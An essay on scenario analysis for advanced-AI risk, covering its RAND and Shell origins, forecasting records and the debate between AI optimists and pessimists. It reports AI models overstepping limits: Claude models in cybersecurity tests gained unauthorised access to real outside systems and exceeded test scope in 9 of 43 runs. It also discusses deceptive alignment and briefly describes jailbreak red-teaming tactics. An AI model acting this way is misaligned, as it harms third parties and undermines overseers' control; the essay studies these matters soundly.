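# How to use scenario analysis to prepare for the risks of advanced AI

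## What scenario analysis is and how it differs from prediction

Scenario analysis is a way of planning for an uncertain future in which planners describe several ways events could unfold and check whether their current plans would work in each. American military analysts developed the method during the Cold War, the oil company Royal Dutch Shell adopted it around 1970, and governments now use it in fields such as transport and public finance. More recently, researchers have applied it to advanced AI, meaning AI at or beyond the level of today's strongest systems. The term includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most intellectual work.

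Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns events that have never happened. One is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible. Planners have no past cases from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer does with house fires, so they need another way to reason about it.

### Scenario, forecast and deep uncertainty

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2018) notes that scholars in the field admit to considerable confusion over what a scenario is. For planning, it is enough to define a scenario as a description of one way the future could go, which people use to test decisions and not as a prediction. A forecast states how likely an event is or when it will happen. Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities or on which model of the situation is right. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*,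 from the American policy research organisation RAND, adds disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, presents four OECD scenarios for how capable AI could be in 2030. If progress stalls, AI systems quickly do tasks that take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human help. If it slows, they are useful assistants. If it continues, they complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work generally. The OECD describes a path to each scenario and gives a historical parallel. The parallel for the stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off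 at about 500 knots.

A forecast on the same subject gives a probability instead. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer from experts in AI forecasting was 20%. Superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, put it at 8%. The study also gives a probability of 18% if AI systems already outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

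The gap between 8% and 20% reflects an underlying disagreement about how AI progress works. Some experts expect shortages of data and energy, or falling returns on investment, to hold progress back, while others expect AI to accelerate it by speeding up AI research. Bengio and colleagues find little expert consensus on which path is most likely, which makes this a case of deep uncertainty. More discussion may not help much. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts debated for months and still disagreed about the risk from AI. It also cites a large survey in which AI experts' answers changed with the wording of the question.

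Scenarios also become outdated. The report draws on evidence published before December 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so anyone using the OECD scenarios now should first check whether the stall scenario is still plausible as described.

### Origins at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s, is usually credited with the method. In 1960 he asked readers how a thermonuclear war, which had no precedent, might start, the different ways the two sides might fight it, and how it might end (extracts in Wohlstetter, 2010, *Herman Kahn*). He also warned American planners against assuming that the Soviet Union would launch the attack that the United States was best prepared to meet.

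Kahn (1967) argued in *The Use of Scenarios* that scenarios force an analyst to work through details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and that they serve as artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. Critics told him that only a paranoid mind could dream up such plots, and that scenarios might be so far from reality as to mislead. He replied that he was not predicting anything, and that history is full of sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand. He conceded that a scenario may be of little or no help with possibilities it leaves out.

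A similar practice developed in France at the same time, around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, describes the American tradition as leaning towards probabilities and the French one towards what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both traditions but followed neither, and required only that a scenario be plausible.

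From 1965, Shell ran a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue, while its own long-range studies suggested that oil would soon become scarce and expensive. Pierre Wack, who ran the scenario work from 1971 to 1981, had first tried Kahn's approach at Shell's French company. He describes the early failures frankly in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). The French exercise combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the oil regime would be liberal or restrictive. The four resulting scenarios did not help anyone make decisions.

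The scenarios that Wack's team presented in September 1972 started from the interests of the oil producers. No country had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the revenue, so none had a reason to pump enough oil to meet forecast demand. One family of scenarios therefore included a supply disruption. The other spelled out what would have to be true for business to go on as usual. The team nicknamed one scenario in that second family "three miracles", because it needed huge oil finds everywhere at once, producers content to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that would require spare capacity. Wack wanted to change how managers pictured their business by getting them to abandon an assumption on which the company was spending money, whereas Kahn had used scenarios to think through a war that he hoped to prevent.

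Wack's team placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973, with the Arab oil embargo. Although the date was wrong, a manager who had prepared for the event was better placed than one who had not considered it.

The story has become the method's founding legend, but it deserves some caution. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios in the following months. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the scenario team in the 1980s. Vipul Naik's review *Scenario planning* finds very little evidence that the method works, and he raises the possibility that the firms that pioneered it were better at planning anyway. Shell also had an interest in what other people believed about oil. *Ghost in a Shell*, a historical study of the scenarios, treats them partly as a strategy for changing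 views of oil's future, and Wack describes presenting them to the governments of the main consuming countries. A scenario can be used to persuade people as well as to test plans, and that includes scenarios published by AI companies.

### Planning for the likeliest future or for a range

Planners usually estimate what the future will be like and then pick the best decision for it. Robert Lempert, a RAND researcher, calls this "predict then act" and recommends the reverse order. The planner starts with a proposed decision, tests it against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails, and then revises it. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes frame the planner's question as which actions today will serve long-term interests across many plausible futures.

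Planning for the most likely future takes little effort and usually works, because most years resemble the year before. But it fails when conditions change sharply, which is when a good plan is most needed. Wack cites five prominent American forecasters who, in the summer of 1981, predicted growth for 1982. Their median forecast was 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. A firm that plans everything around one expected future has no fallback if a different one arrives. For example, an oil company that ordered refineries and tankers for steady growth still owned them when growth stopped.

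When planning for a range of futures goes wrong, the failure is harder to notice. It uses up money and attention on futures that never come, and a plan that is tolerable in every scenario may not be the best plan for any of them. Shell tried to estimate how much it would regret preparing too soon. In 1973 Wack's team added two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock came 5 years late, roughly the time needed to bring a new facility into service, or 15 years late, roughly the time needed to pay it off. Planning for several futures also takes more work. Wack's French team found that describing all four of its scenarios as fully as a normal plan would almost quadruple its workload. Even then, the real future may fall outside the range.

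A simple calculation shows when it is worth preparing for an unlikely scenario. Suppose a measure costs *c*, prevents a loss *L* if AI progress accelerates, and is useless otherwise. If the probability of acceleration is *p*, the measure is worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. A measure that costs 2% of the loss is therefore worth buying whether the probability is 8% or 20%, while one that costs half the loss is not worth buying at either probability. The disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI forecasting experts changes the decision only when the cost is between 8% and 20% of the loss. Someone who plans only for the most likely future would never make this calculation, because both groups think acceleration is improbable. The calculation is crude, since people dispute the size of the loss as much as its probability,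 and few measures prevent a loss entirely.

Forecasts remain useful, and Convergence Analysis presents scenario planning as a complement to them, partly because it helps identify which questions are worth forecasting. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, describes a method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus that combines the two. Scenario analysis also involves some prediction, because anyone who picks four futures out of thousands has already made a rough judgement about which are likely enough to consider.

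### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI changes faster than anyone can study its effects. If policymakers act early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to undo, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may occur before defences are in place.

The dilemma can be sharp in the acceleration scenario, in which each advance in AI research speeds up the next. The clearest proof of acceleration would be acceleration already under way, and a safeguard that takes three years to build won't be ready if a government starts on it one year before it is needed. But a government that builds the safeguard because of an impressive test result may find that the result meant little outside the laboratory. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, but it calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential"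 because of the gaps in the evidence.

Scenario analysis eases the dilemma by splitting the decision into stages. A government can start now on measures that are cheap, useful in many futures, or slow to build. It can also design the costly and restrictive measures now, but wait to adopt them until an agreed event occurs. Someone still has to decide which event is enough evidence, and people will disagree about that.

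Because a scenario only has to be plausible, a planner with enough imagination can find one to justify any measure. Shell's phantom scenarios suggest a partial remedy, which is to include in every set at least one future in which the preparation turns out to be a waste.

### The order of the work

A government department preparing for an acceleration of AI would begin with a scenario set, a small group of contrasting futures against which to test its plans. It would build risk models for the dangerous scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how a hazard leads to harm, with a probability or size for each step. After drafting a plan, it would hold a premortem, in which the team supposes that the plan has already failed and explains why. A red team would then attack the plan to find its flaws. Next, the department would run a tabletop exercise, in which people play decision-makers and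 talk through a simulated crisis.

By then the department would know more about what it lacks and could choose what to prepare. A natural place to start is with no-regret measures, which help in many scenarios and do little harm in the rest. For the measures it holds back, it would set triggers, which are observable events that everyone has agreed in advance will lead to a stated action. Finally, it would check whether any of this had left it better prepared. The steps come in this order because an exercise cannot test a plan that nobody has written. In practice people go back and forth between steps, and a tabletop exercise that goes badly may send them back to the scenarios.

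"Red team" has another meaning in AI. When a company red-teams a model, testers look for faults in the software or its safeguards by trying to make the model misbehave. They might rephrase a forbidden request or break it into harmless-looking steps. When a department red-teams a plan, it tests the assumptions people have made, such as that the company will report the incident or that the official with authority to act will be reachable on a Sunday. A model can do very well in the first kind of test even if the plan for dealing with its failure is very poor.

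### Who does this work on AI

As of 2026, governments do much of this work jointly. The OECD wrote the 2030 scenarios, and the UK's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from the meeting, lists forecasting and risk modelling among the areas for research and describes risk thresholds at which specific action is required.

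Research institutes supply many of the methods. RAND has rehearsed AI crises with people playing senior officials, and its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies which investments would benefit societies whether or not a given risk materialises. A common finding at RAND, according to its *Planning and Preparedness*, is that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. Smaller groups also work on scenarios, and one wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid AI progress with two alternative endings.

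Anthropic has published three scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe, and Convergence Analysis describes what Anthropic expects its research to do in each. In the optimistic scenario, Anthropic's safety techniques help developers train beneficial systems. In the pessimistic one, the techniques fail, and Anthropic uses its methods for measuring safety to convince everyone else of the danger. AI companies more commonly publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. They add that most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

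## Whether advanced AI can be assumed to turn out well

This work would be unnecessary if planners could count on advanced AI turning out well. Many people do, or nearly do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in detail in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to spread over decades, people to stay in control of it, and familiar tools such as regulation and auditing to handle most of the harm. They present this as the median outcome, so someone could accept their account completely and still want a plan for the worse half of the possibilities.

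*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, replies to six claims in *AI as Normal Technology*. The project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. It argues that after that, planners could learn very little from the limits of today's systems.

### Past technologies and the incentive to fix faults

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies unless specific evidence shows otherwise. That pattern includes periods of recklessness. They list American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the cost of accidents. This competition ended after regulation made the companies bear that cost.

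Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods, but they are hopeful about most other technology. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call themselves more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering and drug development. They make an exception for AI because other technologies do not think for themselves, plan escapes or build more powerful successors. The historical argument is therefore strong only as long as AI remains a tool and does not come to act on its own, which is the point in dispute. Regulators of steamboats and mines acted after many people had died, so the precedent is reassuring only about accidents that a society can survive and learn from.

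A second reason for optimism is that a company with an unsafe product should lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads its rivals on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that safety helped determine which companies succeeded.

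Four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as a counterexample. Social media companies have arguably neglected safety, and neither the market nor regulators have done much about it. After a car crash, it is clear which car was involved, but researchers still argue about whether recommendation algorithms cause the harms that people blame on them. The incentive to make products safe works when victims can trace the harm to a product and make its maker pay.

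They also name three situations in which their optimism might prove wrong. Competition could be so intense that AI becomes an exception to the usual pattern. A company could be so powerful that it does enormous damage before it goes out of business. A minor operator could also lose control of an AI agent that escapes and copies itself. They leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that the armed forces depend on the same companies as everyone else, so military rivalry will make governments reluctant to restrain those companies.

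The project's favourite example of weak incentives is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025, after an update that the project describes as untested, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company had not caught the fault beforehand, but once it was public, the company took Grok down briefly and then restored it. Users hardly punished the company, and millions of people went on asking Grok factual questions.

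### Finding and correcting faults in time

Even if companies release faulty systems, the faults may show up while they are still small. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. No organisation would give such a system control of anything important, because a system has to work well on less important tasks first.

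The difficult case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing but harmfully once it has gained power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add protections outside the model, such as limits on what it can access.

Some specialists in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers or users intend, are hopeful for more technical reasons. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people with AI assistance may be able to supervise systems that outperform them. He also argued that researchers do not have to solve the whole problem themselves, because they need only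 build a system that is good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help align the next one. Leike considered the problem tractable, but he did not claim that it would be solved without effort. He resigned in 2024, saying that the company had put new products ahead of safety.

A deceptive AI system would also pass staged tests, and if it would pass a given test as often as a safe system, a pass doesn't help the tester tell which kind it is. The AI Futures Project therefore accepts monitoring and access limits as a way to gain time while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they will be enough later. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has excellent computer security but still worries about whether its own staff work for the enemy. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a developer can inspect a model, while no agency can look inside an employee's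 head. They concede that the value of this depends on how much developers invest in understanding what they see.

Gradual correction works only if people can see a fault and undo its effects. In 2026 a failure in ordinary testing made the first of these harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet.

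Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering records for the outside evaluator METR, staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases to a failure of operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

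An optimist can fairly point out that the damage was limited and that the company disclosed the incidents, notified the victims and changed its practices. But the January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and a search meant to find such cases had missed it.

### How much protection slow adoption gives

If organisations take up AI slowly, society has longer to notice problems. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of prediction software in consequential decisions, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models fail in unexpected ways. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in development but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the history of electricity, which took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central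 power station to raise productivity, because factories had to be redesigned around it.

The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted and that cautious institutions matter less. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospital having decided anything about it, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year. These figures count anyone who uses AI at all, a measure Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

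More recent figures partly support each side, because AI adoption has been faster than expected but still covers a small part of the economy. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Yet AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

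Slow adoption protects people only from harm caused by wider use of AI. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about use inside AI companies, where staff are skilled, regulation is light and each new model can help to build the next. This internal use could continue at full speed even if the rest of the economy took 30 years to absorb AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. The January incident is a small piece of evidence against their view, because it involved an early version of a model that was still being tested, and customers could not have prevented it by being cautious.

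### Uncertainty and the choice of a default

Some optimists argue more generally that nobody can predict the future of AI, so predictions of disaster deserve little weight. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar but more careful argument. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They consider nuclear war different because more observation would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

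The AI Futures Project doubts that the distinction holds, since forecasters of nuclear war also argue about unknown facts. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The project also objects on practical grounds. In early March 2020, the idea that the new coronavirus would cause a global disaster still depended on unproven assumptions, and many people treated this as a reason not to act. The project admits that it picked an example in which the alarm proved correct. It asks only that people act on their best estimate and not treat deep uncertainty about a danger as knowledge that they are safe.

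That criticism is slightly unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor. They never say that governments should ignore speculative risks, and they want more research on them and better early warning. Their example of the asteroid YR4 supports this approach, because astronomers kept measuring it instead of waiting to see whether it would hit.

An estimate of AI risk can depend heavily on the outcome a person expects when their own understanding fails. Suppose a planner has a model that gives a 5% chance of disaster, and she thinks there is an even chance that the model is worthless. If she assumes that a situation she does not understand has a 1% chance of ending in disaster, her overall estimate is 3%. If she assumes 50%, it is 27.5%, even though she is no more uncertain about her model. A low default suits mature engineering such as aviation, where several safeguards usually have to fail together before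 anyone dies. A high default suits a new computer program, which usually fails the first time someone runs it. Anyone who appeals to uncertainty has to argue that advanced AI is more like aviation or more like new software.

Pessimists also need to argue for their prediction. In *Are you just pessimistic?* Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone predicting that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. People could write hundreds of stories that lead to that outcome, but it would still be extremely unlikely unless something powerful was steering towards it. They think a future in which superhuman AI is good for people is a similarly narrow target, because AI could steer towards many different futures, most of them are bad, and current methods give people little ability to choose among them.

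The argument depends mostly on that last claim. Developers train systems towards particular behaviour, test them and discard many that fail, so the number of possible bad goals matters less than how well this process works. It would matter more if developers picked goals at random, since nearly every pick might well be bad. Today's models mostly do what their users ask, which is some evidence that the process works, though the 2026 incidents are evidence that it works imperfectly. Neither observation is enough to establish what would happen with far more capable systems.

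The AI Futures Project assumes by default that AI will keep improving beyond roughly human level, because it sees no reason for progress to stop there. It says that expecting a stop at that level is like guessing that the speed of the fastest runner is also the speed of light. But there could be a limit the project doesn't know of. It concedes that in forecasting, at least, people may already be close to the best performance possible.

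### Optimism bias and the planning fallacy

Psychologists have long found that people are too hopeful about their own lives. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), Neil Weinstein reported that students rated themselves less likely than their classmates to suffer misfortunes and more likely to enjoy successes. People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, an error known as the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "planning fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. They predicted 34 days on average but took 55. Even when the students imagined that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

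The evidence does not show that people who are relaxed about AI are simply biased. Harris and Hahn (2011) showed that the usual method of measuring optimism can make people with unbiased beliefs look optimistic, for statistical reasons alone. Buehler and his colleagues found that people underestimated how long they would need themselves, but not how long others would need. The psychologist Tali Sharot has pointed out that people who are optimistic about their own lives are often pessimistic about their country, and the future of AI is a question about society as a whole.

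Survey results don't fit well with the idea of a general bias. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that 57.5% of AI experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. A bias that everyone shares would not explain why the public is the least optimistic group. Expecting a positive effect also doesn't rule out disaster, because someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of great benefits might truthfully answer "positive".

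People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a bias called the planning fallacy. Developers may make this mistake when they promise that a safeguard will be ready before a dangerous model arrives, so a planner should ask how long similar safeguards took in the past.

### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Records of past forecasts are better evidence than guesses about anyone's psychology. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The table, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved. The first three rows are benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.

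| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Improbable things do happen, and these four results are not independent, since a general acceleration in AI would produce all of them, so they count for less than four separate mistakes. But forecasters have also underestimated AI progress elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes contests that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins, and they continued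 to do so in the second year, after machine learning researchers had adjusted.

The misses since then have been larger. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a top open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In another survey, in April and May 2026, experts and superforecasters estimated how long a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median estimates were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, respectively. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one new model.

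Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them worried about AI, who made predictions for that year. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. *AI 2027* overestimated progress, whereas the superforecasters had underestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. Nor are forecasters too cautious about every technology. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be removing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were.

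All of this concerns what AI can do, so it doesn't show that people underestimated harm. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The experts gave more probability to the AI progress that occurred, but this does not make their view of the danger right. An older analysis of Metaculus predictions, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark results and overestimated other measures, including economic ones to a lesser extent.

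Some of the errors were more closely related to harm. Forecasters in the Epoch AI survey gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many of them had not expected AI to give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. They underestimated a dangerous ability, but the survey's results show no attack that followed from it. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

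Faster progress weakens the optimistic assumption that there will be enough time to notice and correct faults. If AI reaches a given level of capability in two years instead of six, there are four fewer years in which to do this. A planner can draw that conclusion without taking a position on how dangerous that level is.

### How likely a disaster must be for preparation to pay

A planner who cannot settle these disputes can ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a particular measure to be worth its cost. The earlier calculation about accelerating AI progress assumed that a measure prevents the whole loss. If it costs *C* and averts only a share *r* of the loss *L*, it pays when the probability of the disaster, *p*, meets this condition:

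*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Preparing for an AI disaster can be worth the money even if the disaster is unlikely and the preparation would avert only a small part of the loss. Suppose a government could spend $2 billion to avert 5% of the loss from a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The preparation would save $50 billion if the disaster happened, so it is worth funding if the probability of the disaster is above 4% ($2 billion divided by $50 billion).

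Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind because there is no record of past AI catastrophes and no precise model of them, and estimates of their probability often differ by a factor of ten or more. The break-even form helps somewhat, since the planner only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 4%, but it doesn't help when serious estimates fall on both sides of that figure.

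The other inputs are just as uncertain, and people tend to examine them less. If the preparation averts 1% of the loss instead of 5%, the threshold rises from 4% to 20%. If the loss is ten years away and the government discounts the future at 3% a year, the threshold rises from 4% to about 5.4%. It falls from 4% to 2% if the preparation would also bring $1 billion of benefits if no disaster occurred, as better computer security might. Someone who sets *L* very high, by counting human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, can justify nearly any expense at nearly any probability, so the calculation is no longer a useful guide. The calculation also doesn't show whether the same $2 billion would do more good elsewhere.

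The most serious omission is the harm that preparation can itself do. If the measure causes expected damage worth $3 billion, its total cost is $5 billion and the threshold rises to 10%. If it makes the disaster worse, *r* is negative and no probability is high enough to justify the measure. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies would make things worse, because they would concentrate power, leave everyone exposed to the same flaws in the same models, and shut out most safety researchers. They add that nobody knows how to put a monetary value on the freedom lost. The AI Futures Project answers that it does not propose to ban open models while leaving large companies alone, and that rules for those companies, or treaties between states, could reduce both kinds of danger.

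Testing can also do harm. Developers and governments run cybersecurity tests to learn how dangerous a model is, and they often switch off its safeguards to do so. This was the case in the four incidents with the misconfigured connection and in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, a harm that few people would have thought to plan for in a safety test.

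Some measures are worth taking even if the probability of catastrophe is low, so the two camps can support them without agreeing on that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, transparency requirements for developers and international cooperation. So does the AI Futures Project, which calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The two camps disagree about restrictive measures, such as requiring a licence to build powerful models, because a wrong decision either way would do serious harm.

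## How the risks of past technologies were underestimated, and how often warnings were false

A government can ignore a real danger, or it can spend money and restrict people to prevent one that doesn't exist. Past technologies provide examples of both mistakes. In the four cases below, capable organisations underestimated a risk, each for a different reason. To judge how seriously to take a new warning, a planner also needs to know how many earlier warnings were false alarms, meaning that they led to action against a risk later shown not to exist. Researchers disagree about how many there were.

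### Castle Bravo and the missing mechanism

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The planners had expected an explosion of 6 megatons, but it reached 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away, and the authorities evacuated 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also contaminated 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of a liver disease that the radiation may have made worse.

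Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, reject the explanation that popular histories give for the size of the explosion. In those histories, the designers failed to realise how much lithium-7, the more common of two forms of lithium in the bomb's fuel, would add to the reaction. Modern calculations at the Los Alamos laboratory, where both work, show that lithium-7 contributed little, and a check at the Livermore laboratory gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other flaw in the original calculations and say the real reason may never be fully understood.

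The error in the fallout forecast is better documented, and it mattered more to the islanders. In *Castle Bravo*, a history published by an American defence agency, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) report that the bomb's designers had given an upper limit of 15 megatons before the test. The task force's policy was to use the upper limit when protecting people and the most probable yield when protecting equipment. A smaller explosion would still have contaminated the atolls. A 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing.

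The forecasters for the Bravo nuclear test assumed that dangerous fallout would come from a column of debris about 15 miles wide. They expected debris in the stratosphere to stay there, as dust from the Krakatoa eruption had, until it was too thinly spread and too weakly radioactive to hurt anyone. An earlier test seemed to support this, because scientists had failed to find most of its fallout. But the top of the Bravo cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and it was full of pulverised coral. Grains as large as half a millimetre fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll, and potentially lethal fallout began to reach its uninhabited northern islands within five hours.

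The forecasters had tried to be cautious. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout when experience suggested six, counted smaller particles than earlier studies had, and widened the predicted area by 15 degrees on each side instead of the usual 10. None of this helped much, because the model left out the main source of the fallout. If they had extended the danger zone by 40 miles to allow for the true size of the cloud, it would have included Rongelap and neighbouring Rongerik.

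The planners had been warned in July 1953, when a scientist named Plank reported that fallout from an earlier test might have come from the top of its cloud. They did not rely entirely on the stratosphere to trap debris, and they kept a rule about wind direction that their own weather officer wanted to relax. But they calculated that particles from the top of the cloud would take more than 12 hours to land and would be harmless by then, so they treated the question as having no practical importance.

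The danger was less obvious before the test than it may seem. An Air Force officer named Lulejian wrote afterwards that scaling up the results of a small explosion in Nevada would have revealed it. Kunkle and Ristvet found that scientists had done this months before the test, and the result had put the inhabited atolls well clear of hazardous fallout. Kunkle works at the laboratory that designed the bomb and Ristvet at the defence agency, so they have some reason to judge the planners kindly, but their account of the cloud is based on photographs, fallout samples and measurements from later tests.

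### Challenger and the managers' odds

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster joint had failed and let hot gas escape. All seven people on board died. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

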